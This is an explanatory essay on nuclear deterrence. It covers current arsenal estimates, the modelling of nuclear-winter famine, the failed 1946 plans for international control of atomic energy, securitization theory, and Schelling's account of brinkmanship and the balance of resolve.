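# Nuclear deterrence and human survival: how the risk of mutual annihilation became an instrument of national strategy

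## What is nuclear deterrence, and what could a nuclear war destroy?

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening a nuclear response that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. The United States tested the first nuclear weapon in 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in 1949. Over the next four decades, the two governments built tens of thousands of warheads, largely in the name of deterrence. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study Congress ordered from the country's main scientific advisory body, describes each side as trying to amass enough destructive power that fear of catastrophic retaliation would keep the other from using its weapons first. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. Those with the largest arsenals protect themselves by threatening a war that could also destroy them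 and much of humanity.

### Two states and a province

Suppose two neighbors, A and B, have 100 nuclear missiles each, and B wants to seize a province of A. A's government announces that it will destroy B's cities if B's army crosses the border. If this threat keeps B from invading, A has deterred B. Now suppose B's army already holds the province, and A makes the same threat to get it out. Strategists call this compellence, which means using a threat to make an opponent do something or stop something it has already begun. Compellence is usually harder than deterrence because B has to give something up publicly.

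A may also have an ally without nuclear weapons. A promise to defend that ally with A's own forces, including nuclear ones, is called extended deterrence. The difficulty is persuading B that A would risk its own cities to protect its ally's. NATO is the main current example. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the annual count for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that the United States keeps about 100 to 120 nuclear bombs in its own custody at airbases in five or six other NATO countries.

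Whether any of these threats works depends on what B expects. Write G for what B would gain from the province, L for what it would lose in a nuclear retaliation, and p for the chance, as B sees it, that A would really retaliate. B attacks only if

G > p × L.

If B values its cities a thousand times as much as the province, any chance of retaliation above one in a thousand is enough to deter B. This is a drastic simplification, because it assumes B's government is calculating, well informed and in control of its army. But it shows why a threat that A would probably be mad to carry out can still deter.

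B could also launch first and aim at A's missiles. If such a first strike could destroy all 100, A could not carry out its threat to retaliate. Knowing this, A might be tempted to launch early in a crisis. If ten missiles would survive, hidden in submarines for instance, and ten are enough to wreck B's cities, then A has a second-strike capability, meaning it can retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a nuclear attack. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China may now keep up to 34 warheads with its operational forces. They think this, together with an early-warning system still in development, is meant to strengthen China's second-strike capability.

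When A and B both have a second-strike capability, each can destroy the other even if the other strikes first. This condition is called mutual assured destruction, or MAD. It can exist whether or not either government wants it, although American planners also used "assured destruction" as a standard for how many weapons to buy.

### The arsenals in 2026

The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces, while stored ones would need some preparation before use. The last column adds retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

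| Country | Deployed | Stored | Usable stockpile | Total with retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 10 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 105 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 178 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
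| World | 4,012 | 5,733 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads sit on ballistic missiles on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The world total peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), and most of the fall since then came in the 1990s. The total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. SIPRI's estimate of the usable stockpile rose by about 130 over the year to January 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

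### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion over a city kills immediately through heat, blast and radiation. The heat sets fire to materials kilometers away, and the shock wave brings down buildings and starts more fires in the rubble. Where there is enough to burn, the fires can merge into a firestorm, in which a strong column of hot air carries soot upward.

The soot's effect on climate depends on how high it rises. In the lower atmosphere, rain and settling remove it within days or weeks. In the stratosphere, above the weather, it can stay for years, spread around the globe and block sunlight. The land below cools quickly, rainfall drops and crops fail, even in countries that had no part in the war. Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three co-authors made this argument famous in *Science* at the end of 1983, under the name "nuclear winter". Their paper is now mainly of historical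 interest. The National Academies note that many of the early studies assumed exchanges of tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, which no longer exist in such numbers.

Modern estimates of the effects of nuclear war disagree. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) compares two of them. Xia et al. estimated that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. Reisner et al. expected milder effects because, in their estimate, the fires would produce and spread less soot.

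The larger figures come from a chain of models that Xia's team published in *Nature Food* in 2022. The team modelled six hypothetical week-long wars, each putting a fixed amount of soot into the stratosphere, from 5 to 150 million tonnes. A climate model calculated how the soot would change sunlight, temperature and rain. The team fed those changes into a crop model for maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and into a separate model of ocean fisheries. They then calculated how many calories would be left in each country in the second year after the war, when people would have already eaten the stored food.

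| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths | People without food by end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

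The first five rows show wars between India and Pakistan. The last row shows a war in which weapons fall on the United States, Russia, China, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. That war lowers the average temperature over the world's cropland by as much as 14.8°C. For comparison, the globe as a whole was about 5°C colder than today during the last ice age. Calories from the main crops fall by around 90% three to four years after the war. Even the smallest war cuts these calories by 7%, a bigger shock than any since records began in 1961.

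The right-hand column counts the people who would starve if each country gave everyone else a bare 1,911 calories a day, all international trade in food stopped, and people ate half of the grain that now goes to livestock. The figures are based on the 2010 population of 6.7 billion. With equal sharing across the world, no household waste and all the livestock's crop feed going to people, the team found enough food for everyone even at 47 million tonnes, but not at 150 million. So a good part of the 2.5 billion deaths in the 47 million tonne case would result from closed borders and unequal sharing. Those are choices, though perhaps not ones that frightened governments would make differently.

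The study left out some things that would help, such as greenhouses, hardier crops and foods that need little light. It also left out shortages of fuel and fertilizer, stronger ultraviolet light and radioactive contamination, all of which would make matters worse.

### How much soot would reach the stratosphere?

Everything in the right-hand column depends on the soot amounts in the left-hand column. Xia's team took those amounts from earlier work instead of simulating burning cities, and Reisner's group disagrees with them about the soot.

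Smoke from the large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose high into the stratosphere as sunlight heated it, and it lasted for months. This gives some support to the mechanism but little evidence about the quantity of soot, because those fires lofted at most about 0.02 million tonnes, and the smallest war in the table assumes 250 times as much. The research community is also small. Owen Toon, who wrote the 1983 paper with four others, also co-wrote the 2022 one.

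The National Academies' committee identified the main gaps in knowledge, but it did no modeling of its own and did not choose between the camps. Nobody has good figures for how much there is to burn in a modern city, how rubble burns compared with standing buildings, what share of the smoke would be black soot, how high the plumes would rise, or how much of the smoke rain would wash out on the way up. Each step adds to the uncertainty of the one before, and the committee judged the gaps widest at the two ends of the chain, in the fires and in the human response.

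The committee also questioned the size of the wars, because it thought a state was more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it. It proposed four scenarios for future work, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. The largest is less than half the size of the 4,400-weapon case, but the cooling would not necessarily be halved, since the loss of sunlight may level off once the smoke is thick enough. The committee's main recommendation was that several modeling groups run the same scenarios and compare results, as climate scientists have long done for global warming. Xia's team had only one climate run for each war larger than the smallest.

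A second assessment is due in 2027 from a UN scientific panel. In December 2024, the General Assembly voted to set up the panel, with 144 states in favour and Britain, France and Russia against, according to UNA-UK, a British association that campaigns for the United Nations. The panel has 21 members, and its remit includes radiological effects, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. The American study did not cover fallout.

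### Ruined states, collapsed civilization, extinct species

Species risk is the danger that a war or a technology destroys civilization or humanity as a whole. Those are two different outcomes, and neither is the same as the ruin of the countries at war. Tomonaga, a doctor from Nagasaki who survived the atomic bomb and is a deputy chair of the UN panel, told reporters that he hoped to show that "a nuclear war would annihilate the human race", The Japan Times reported. News coverage also often equates nuclear war with human extinction. *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (Benton, 2026) describes a commission of *The Lancet* that compared 17 threats by the years of healthy life that would be lost, a measure that does not separately record whether anyone survives.

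We can be about as sure that a large nuclear war would ruin the countries fighting it as we can be about any unprecedented event. The 360 million direct deaths are enough to support this claim without a climate model, and it is the only one of these claims that MAD requires. The claim is weaker for smaller arsenals. In the smallest war scenario between India and Pakistan, 27 million people would die, roughly 2% of the two populations, and both states might well survive in some form.

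A big nuclear war could plausibly cause civilization to collapse, meaning that the government, trade and food supply that large populations depend on would break down across much of the world, but this is much harder to establish. It would depend on the amount of soot, which is disputed, and on how people behaved. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* (October 2026), Nick Ritchie, a professor of international security, argued that even a limited exchange could set off failures in food, water, energy and finance far from any explosion, because modern systems are run for efficiency and have little slack. If he is right, civilization could collapse with less soot than the famine models suggest. But this is an inference from other kinds of disaster, and the National Academies found the modeling of such effects too limited to determine how far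 they would go or how quickly societies might recover.

Extinction has the weakest support. To cause it, a nuclear war would have to kill nearly everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave the survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think a war is unlikely to do this directly, though it would badly damage humanity's ability to cope with later crises. Even in the table's worst case, more than a billion people would have food, and wheat would still grow fairly well in Australia. Extinction is still possible, particularly if a war coincided with an engineered pandemic or some other disaster, but people who cite the famine studies as proof of it overstate what the studies found.

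### Whose survival?

The inequality B used to weigh its attack includes B's gains and losses but nobody else's. Yet in the war between India and Pakistan that puts 27 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, the soot alone would cut calories from crops and fish by less than 10% in those two countries, but by 30% to 86% in China, Russia, the United States, France, North Korea and the United Kingdom, none of which is fighting. According to a summary by defensehub, *Reevaluating the Unthinkable* (2024), by James Scouras, Lauren Ice and Megan Proper of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, argues that American deterrence policy similarly considers the direct effects of an exchange but neglects what nuclear winter could do to countries outside it.

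Scholars of international relations use the term securitization for when a speaker presents an issue to an audience as a threat to something's survival to justify extraordinary measures. The thing the speaker says is in danger is the referent object. When a government explains its nuclear weapons, the referent object is usually the state or its allies, although a speaker discussing the same weapons could name humanity instead. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (June 2026) reported that states increasingly rely on these weapons "as instruments of national power". Deterrence uses a risk to everyone as a national tool, which raises the question of whose survival it serves.

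## Why was the bomb not treated as a threat to all humanity after 1945?

In 1945 and 1946, many scientists and several governments described the atomic bomb as a danger to all humanity. The leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared in November 1945 that there could be no adequate military defense against it and that no nation could keep a monopoly on it. In June 1946, the American government proposed that an international body own or manage every mine and plant that could help make a bomb. The Soviet government rejected the proposal. Talks at the United Nations continued until 1949, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb that August. Securitization theorists have used the episode to explain why governments rarely put the survival of humanity ahead of the survival of the state. The episode is a hard test of their theory, because distrust between Washington and Moscow may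 be enough to explain what happened.

### The scientists' campaign

The idea of international control predates the bomb. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the Danish physicist Niels Bohr raised his fears about the new weapon with Winston Churchill in May 1944 and with Franklin Roosevelt that August. Neither took up his proposals.

In June 1945, a group of seven scientists led by the physicist James Franck wrote a report for the Secretary of War. They worked in Chicago on the Manhattan Project, the American program to build the bomb. The Franck Report advised against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning and proposed showing it first to representatives of other countries, in a desert or on a barren island. Its main reason was that other countries would find it hard to trust a government that said it wanted to give up the weapon after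 building it in secret and using it by surprise. The report also suggested two ways to control the weapon afterwards. Governments could ration uranium ore so that no country had enough for a bomb, though this would also rule out large-scale nuclear power. Or they could allow more mining and keep track of every pound of uranium.

The Franck Report also appealed to American self-interest. It argued that other countries could catch up within a few years, and that the United States would do badly in an arms race because so many of its people and factories were in a few large cities. So from the beginning, the case for control was about the safety of one state as well as the safety of humanity. Four senior scientists then advised the government that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6.

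After the war, the atomic scientists formed a national federation, lobbied Congress and founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which put its first Doomsday Clock on the cover in 1947. Many wanted a United Nations agency to control nuclear materials, while Albert Einstein and the chemist Harold Urey wanted a world government. In *The Atlantic* in November 1945, Einstein proposed that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain set up this government and that the Americans give it the secret of the bomb. He guessed that an atomic war might kill two-thirds of humanity, but he did not think it would end civilization, because the survivors could rebuild. The campaign was overwhelmingly American, and the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, did not begin until a decade later.

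### What the Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have controlled

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) turned the general idea into a detailed plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. The five were consultants to the State Department. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity, and J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. They reported to a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, so their work is usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

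The consultants first tried to design an inspection system to enforce a ban on atomic weapons, but they gave it up. Most of the steps toward nuclear power are also steps toward a bomb, so inspectors would have had to follow uranium through every mine, factory and reactor. A single enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would also have had to question people of every rank and track where scientists worked, and the consultants doubted that able people would want such a job. They also thought that suspicion alone would push governments to cheat, because a government that feared its rival was secretly building bombs would have a strong reason to build its own.

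The consultants proposed instead to transfer the dangerous work from national governments to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium deposits, enrich uranium, run the reactors and plants that made plutonium, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still use radioactive tracers, small research reactors and, under license, power reactors with "denatured" fuel. This fuel contained an added substance that made it unfit for bombs, and removing it required a complicated plant. The consultants thought a government that diverted the fuel from one large power reactor would need two or three years to make a few weapons.

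The plan was feasible because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, so an agency that controlled uranium would control the first step toward any bomb. Cheating would also be easier to recognize than under a simple ban, where an inspector who found an enrichment plant would have to work out what it was for. Under the Authority, any government running such a plant would already be breaking the rules.

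The consultants said less about what would happen next. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries so that none had a decisive share. If a government seized the plants on its territory, others would notice and could seize those on their own territory to prepare for atomic war. The most ambitious plan of the period therefore still relied on the threat of retaliation as its last safeguard, although retaliation would be delayed by many months while countries rearmed.

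### Who would have to disarm first?

The United States had about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, and no other country had any. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* set only part of the order in which the United States would give up this monopoly. During the talks, the Americans would reveal enough theory for other delegations to judge the plan. Once governments had ratified a charter, an international Authority would survey and take control of uranium and thorium everywhere, including in the Soviet Union. The United States would later transfer its production plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, along with its industrial know-how. It would hand over weapons research and bomb design last.

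The consultants left the date for giving up the bombs to negotiation. Acheson's committee added in its covering letter that the United States need not stop making bombs when the plan was proposed, or even when the Authority began work. The consultants also reassured American readers that if the plan broke down halfway, the United States would be in a favorable position because it would still have plants on its soil. The government published all this, so Soviet officials could read it.

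President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. On June 14, 1946, Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He kept the Authority but added demands that violations bring swift and certain punishment and that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to use its veto to protect a violator. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded by proposing a treaty that would ban the weapons first and leave the methods of control for later discussion.

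| | Acheson–Lilienthal plan | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and dangerous plants | Owned or leased by the Authority | Owned or managed by the Authority | Left to national governments |
| Inspection | A supporting role, mainly to find secret mining | Wide access for the Authority's inspectors | None specified at first |
| Punishment | Not settled | Swift penalties, with no veto | Each state passes its own laws, and the veto remains |
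| American bombs | Date left to negotiation | Production ends and bombs go once controls and penalties are working | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |

Each government wanted the other to take the first serious risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory and hand over its uranium while the Americans still had bombs. If the plan then collapsed, the United States would still have a monopoly on the bomb, along with a much better map of Soviet industry. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would destroy their bombs before anyone could check whether Soviet scientists were building some.

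In December 1946, the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the main points of Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The following June, the Soviet government offered periodic inspection of plants that states had declared, but it would not accept international ownership or give up the veto. The General Assembly approved the majority's plan in 1948. The commission's *International control of atomic energy and the prohibition of atomic weapons* (1949) presented that plan as the "necessary basis" for control, although the Soviet Union, the only other country close to having a bomb, had refused it. The commission suspended its work in July 1949, a month before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

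### Claims made for humanity and claims made for a bloc

Most securitization happens between states or other political groups. The usual explanation, according to Buzan and Wæver's *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), is that such groups can easily portray one another as threats, while a speaker who claims to defend the whole world has trouble finding an audience that can act. But Buzan and Wæver thought this explanation was incomplete, and they introduced the term "macrosecuritization" for claims that something larger than a state, such as humanity or civilization, is under threat. Their examples were the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the "war on terror".

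Buzan and Wæver put the Cold War on the same list as the campaign against the bomb because each bloc claimed to defend a way of life that everyone on Earth could share, and each used that claim to link and rank many smaller conflicts. A civil war in Greece or a strike in France became part of one struggle. The atomic scientists saw the bomb itself as the threat, while governments fighting the Cold War saw it as protection against the threat from the other bloc.

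In 1945, the Soviet Union was still officially an ally, and the Cold War did not yet determine how governments thought about every issue. By March 1947, when Truman asked Congress for money to support Greece and Turkey against communism, it shaped their thinking on almost all of them. Scientists who warned that the bomb threatened all humanity then faced an argument more appealing than national self-interest, since an American who supported keeping the bomb could sincerely believe that it protected freedom everywhere.

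### Sears on why great powers accept some threats to humanity

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, asked why some attempts to present a danger as a threat to humanity succeed. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) had argued that security policy should aim to protect humankind as a whole, and that treating a threat to everyone as a matter of national security could make the threat worse. His dissertation took a historical approach. He used the term "macrosecuritization failure" for cases in which someone with a reasonable claim to be heard presents a danger as a threat to humanity and proposes extraordinary action, but states do not do enough to remove or reduce it.

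*Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page that reprints the dissertation's abstract, gives the mechanism he proposed. No world authority can declare an emergency on behalf of humanity and then act on it, so the decision falls to the great powers. Within each one, a story about the survival of humanity competes with a story about the survival of the nation. If the first prevails among the great powers, they may agree to act together. If the second prevails, they fear one another more than the common danger. Sears thought three things decided the contest:

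- how stable the distribution of power between states is
- how much influence the people promoting each story have over their own government
- what political leaders believe about the threats they face

*Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023), a tribute by a colleague at Cambridge, reports that Sears thought the great powers had accepted nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter as threats to humanity that called for extraordinary action. He thought they had not done so in the cases of international control of atomic energy, climate change, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, artificial intelligence or biodiversity loss. He counted the hole in the ozone layer as at least a partial success.

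Belfield doubted that Sears should have counted the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as a success, because the Soviet Union signed it and then launched the largest biological weapons program in history. Sears was right to include it if a signed agreement is enough, but he defined failure in terms of the danger, so he was probably wrong if success requires the danger to fall. Belfield also thought Sears had missed a good example of cooperation between the great powers in their limits on missile defenses.

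A simpler explanation for much of the list is that the great powers tended to agree when they had to give up little. The campaign against proliferation mostly restricted other countries' weapons. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty, partly because the United States had nuclear ones. Manufacturers could find substitutes for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Atomic control, by contrast, would have required the United States to give up its most powerful weapon and the Soviet Union to give up its chance to get one. Perhaps appeals to humanity succeed when national interests are weak, and are more a sign of agreement than a cause of it. To show otherwise, Sears would need a case in which governments gave up something they badly wanted because they had come to believe humanity was in danger.

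### Was distrust enough to sink the plan?

Sears's three conditions describe 1946 well. Power was shifting quickly, and the American consultants expected other countries to transform the situation within five to twenty years. The scientists had the public's attention, but generals, diplomats and members of Congress had more influence over policy. On August 1, while Baruch was offering to share atomic secrets with an international authority, Truman signed a law that barred officials from sharing them even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. Truman had expressed his own beliefs in July, when he wrote to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm.

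Stalin decided to build a bomb before there was any American plan for him to reject. In August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, he put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a crash program.

But distrust could have produced the same result without any contest between stories about security. Suppose a government must take the first risk under a plan for control. Let V be what it would gain if the plan worked, C what it would lose if the other side cheated, and q the chance of cheating. It should accept only if

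(1 − q) × V > q × C, or q < V / (V + C).

If V and C are equal, the government should refuse whenever it thinks cheating is more likely than not. If V is nine times as large as C, it should accept if the chance of cheating is below 90%. This supports part of Sears's argument. A leader who counted the survival of humanity as part of V could tolerate much more distrust than one who counted only the nation's advantage.

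Concern for humanity can also make C larger. An American official might have believed that a secret Soviet monopoly would lead to an atomic war or a worldwide dictatorship, and a Soviet official might have believed something similar about an American monopoly. Either could have refused to go first out of concern for humanity, so we cannot tell from the refusals alone which story had prevailed.

The terms of the plan are better evidence of how much Baruch wanted an agreement. He demanded that no country be able to veto its own punishment for breaking the treaty. Acheson thought that Baruch's language about punishment added nothing useful and would make Soviet agreement almost impossible. If a great power broke the treaty by building bombs, the others would have to decide whether to fight it, whatever the Security Council's voting rules. The veto was also one of the few protections the Soviet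 Union had in an organization where the United States could usually count on a majority. Baruch's defenders could reply that a treaty without penalties would have been worthless, but it is hard to see why someone who wanted agreement above all else would have made this demand.

The plan would probably have failed even without Baruch's changes. The milder version would still have put foreign managers in charge of mines and plants inside Stalin's police state, and the Soviet bomb program was already under way. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several of its causes would each have been enough. They cite growing mistrust, conflicts of interest around the world and the gap between what the two governments expected, and they judge that by mid-1946 the American administration had lost whatever hope it had. They also warn that historians have written much less about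 the Soviet side, which makes any claim about what Stalin might have accepted less certain.

National security concerns therefore explain the design of the American plan better than its failure. They explain why the United States would give up its bombs last and why the consultants promised that it would still be ahead if the plan broke down. But the historical record gives little reason to think that a more generous American offer would have secured agreement. The *Acheson–Lilienthal Report* had said that the plan would be unwise without some hope of good faith, and by the summer of 1946 neither government saw much good faith in the other.

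### A danger that was still in the future

In 1946, the bomb's threat to humanity also lay mostly in the future. The nine bombs that existed then could have destroyed several cities, but even the smallest war in the famine studies involves far more. The scientists were asking governments to give up a real advantage to prevent an arms race that had barely started.

Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) argue in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* that modern states assume a future without an end. Anyone who says that nuclear weapons could end humanity questions this assumption and challenges the system of sovereign states that depends on it. Officials who work within that system tend to "eternalize" the danger, interpreting it as something humanity can live with indefinitely. Uchaev and Kvartalnov find this tendency in the 1940s debates on atomic control and in the climate negotiations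 of 1987 to 1992.

This account fits the later period, when governments learned to treat the bomb as a permanent part of world politics. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) examines how such dependence develops. The account fits 1946 less well, because officials in Washington were openly discussing the bomb's power to destroy cities and the need to change the rules of sovereignty. Governments can also imagine the death of their own state, and often talk about it when they want larger armies. Perhaps the distinction is that the system of states would survive the destruction of one state but not the end of humanity. But then the obstacle may be less about time than about how much sovereignty states would have to give up for the remedy.

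### Can state survival and species survival be separated?

Lewis-Jones argues in *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival* that deterrence is itself a kind of securitization. It presents an adversary as a threat to the state's existence, and uses that threat to justify preparing for a war that could kill much of humanity. Lewis-Jones says this confuses two kinds of danger. Many threats to a state are "symbolic", endangering its institutions or standing, while nuclear war would physically destroy whole populations. He concludes that the physical threat should come first. He therefore thinks campaigners are mistaken to aim only at reducing the prestige of nuclear weapons, the approach behind much support for a treaty banning them. He is willing to consider a world government with a monopoly of nuclear force.

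The distinction between danger to a state and danger to its people is useful for an attack such as 9/11, which did not threaten the existence of the American population. It is much less useful for the Soviet Union in 1946, when the two dangers were hard to tell apart. Some 27 million Soviet citizens had died in a war that ended only a year earlier, and the United States had just destroyed two cities with one bomb each. Soviet leaders had many other motives, including power over their neighbors, but their fear of physical destruction was reasonable.

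Lewis-Jones's later article, *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (2025), comes closer to the problem the negotiators faced. It argues that national security depends on the security of humanity, because a state cannot survive if civilization collapses, but that governments will protect humanity only if they can present this as in their national interest. The Americans did this in 1946. The Secretary of State had asked Acheson's committee to study the safeguards "necessary to protect this Government", and the consultants made the relative safety of the United States one of their tests for any plan. This framing made the proposal easier to defend in Washington, but it also gave Moscow reason to see the proposal as a way of preserving American superiority. Although both sides had an interest in survival, they still had to bargain over which would be weaker during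 the years before the plan took full effect.

### Who would have spoken for humanity?

If such a plan succeeded, someone would have to decide what humanity is, what threatens it and which emergency measures are acceptable. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) fear that powerful states would make those decisions and present their own interests as everyone's. Measures that governments already use in the name of national security, such as surveillance and intervention, could then spread across the world with fewer limits.

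The 1946 talks give some support to this worry. The commission consisted of the members of the Security Council plus Canada. Most of Africa and much of Asia were still under colonial rule and had no say. The richest uranium mine known at the time was in the Belgian Congo, and the Authority could have taken control of its ore under a treaty that no Congolese person had helped to write.

Four leading Soviet scientists made a cruder version of the argument in an open letter to Einstein in November 1947, saying that world government would be a cover for American capitalists who wanted to dominate other countries. The letter followed the official Soviet line closely, but the suspicion had some basis, because the United States then had the only bombs and a reliable majority in the United Nations.

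Hobson and Corry do not conclude that governments should ignore threats to humanity. Their criticism also applies to what happened without an agreement, when a few governments built arsenals that could starve people in countries they had never consulted. The practical questions are who sits on the controlling body, how others could overrule it, and whether its most powerful members would have to obey the same rules. In his reply to the Soviet scientists in early 1948, Einstein wrote mainly about the danger of leaving nations fully sovereign. He did not say how a world government would win the trust of people who expected their enemies to run it.

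## How can a risk of shared destruction give one side leverage?

After the talks on international control failed, the American and Soviet governments each had to decide what their own bombs could achieve. West Berlin was the hardest test of extended deterrence, the use of nuclear threats to protect allies. The city lay deep inside East Germany, and NATO could not hold it with non-nuclear forces. Soviet leaders had little reason to believe that an American president would risk American cities to defend it. Arms Control Wonk (2017), a blog about nuclear weapons, traces much of the strategic theory of the late 1950s to this problem.

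The best-known answer comes from the economist Thomas Schelling (1960), who argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a government that could not credibly threaten to start a nuclear war could still threaten to create a chance of one. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". Using it is called brinkmanship: deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster so that the other side gives way first.

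### Why the threatener has to give up some control

A president who says that the United States may go to war over Berlin will still have a choice when Soviet troops arrive, and the Soviet government can expect the president to choose survival. One remedy is commitment, which means arranging things in advance so that backing down is impossible or very damaging. The American troops in Europe served this purpose as a "trip wire", because a Soviet attack would draw the United States into the fighting whether or not it wanted to join.

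Commitment works by leaving the opponent to make the last choice that can prevent disaster, which Schelling called the "last clear chance". If you park your car across a road, another driver has to decide whether to hit it. This is easy when you only want to stop someone from passing. To compel someone to act, you have to start something dangerous that will continue until they give in. Nobody will willingly start something that is certain to kill them, but they might start something with a small risk of doing so.

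Schelling gave the example of a passenger in a rowing boat. If the passenger threatens to tip the boat over and drown everyone, the others will not believe the threat. If the passenger starts rocking the boat, they may give in, because it could now tip over by accident. In its purest form, the threat would be a box containing a roulette wheel with a known chance each day of starting a total war. Its owner would switch it on and prove to the Soviet government that it would stop only if the owner's demands were met. The owner would never have to decide to start the war, so the Soviet government could not count on the owner's good sense to prevent it.

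Schelling described the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper toward the bottom, rather than a cliff edge where leaders stand safely and decide whether to jump. The footing is uneven, so neither the people on it nor anyone watching can be sure how much danger the next step will add. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he made the wider argument that the power to hurt is a form of bargaining power, and he imagined two climbers tied together on the slope. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but Pauly and McDermott explain in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023) that each can still frighten the other by stepping closer to the edge or standing on one foot.

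This reasoning also changed the purpose of small wars. An army too weak to stop a Soviet invasion could still deter one, because any fighting between the superpowers would raise the chance of a nuclear war that neither wanted. Schelling compared NATO's forces to a series of trip wires, each with some chance of setting off a general war. President Kennedy reasoned similarly during the Berlin crisis of 1961. In a letter that Pauly and McDermott quote, he told NATO's commander that Soviet leaders would believe in the nuclear deterrent only if NATO was ready to fight at a lower level of violence, which would show them the risk of escalation. He included selective nuclear attacks among the options and accepted that the allies would only partly control what followed.

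The risk has to be real, and a government cannot create it by announcing that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, warns that leaders can use vague nuclear language to frighten people even when there is no serious threat of attack, and he wants governments to learn to distinguish such language from serious threats. Schelling's strategy also depends on the belief that there is a strong possibility of war that nobody intends, according to RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5*, a scholarly discussion of the historian Marc Trachtenberg's work. If leaders could always stop in time, deliberately raising the risk of war would not frighten anyone.

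### A floor and a ceiling on the risk

Return to countries A and B, and suppose that B's army already holds A's province. A starts a blockade that has some chance, p, of leading to nuclear war before the dispute ends. B makes the same comparison as before, so it should withdraw if p × L(B), its expected loss from war, is larger than g, its gain from keeping the province. But A now shares the risk. If the province is worth v to A and a war would cost it L(A), A should run the risk only if p × L(A) is smaller than v. The threat is therefore usable if

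g / L(B) < p < v / L(A).

If a war would do 1,000 units of harm to each country, and the province is worth 10 to B (g) and 30 to A (v), then A's threat works only when the risk of war (p) is between 1% and 3%. Below 1%, B does better by staying, and above 3%, A would rather lose the province. The war would hurt both countries equally, but A has leverage because it values the province three times as much and can therefore tolerate three times the risk. Strategists call this comparison the balance of resolve. If B cared as much as A, no risk large enough to make B leave would be acceptable to A.

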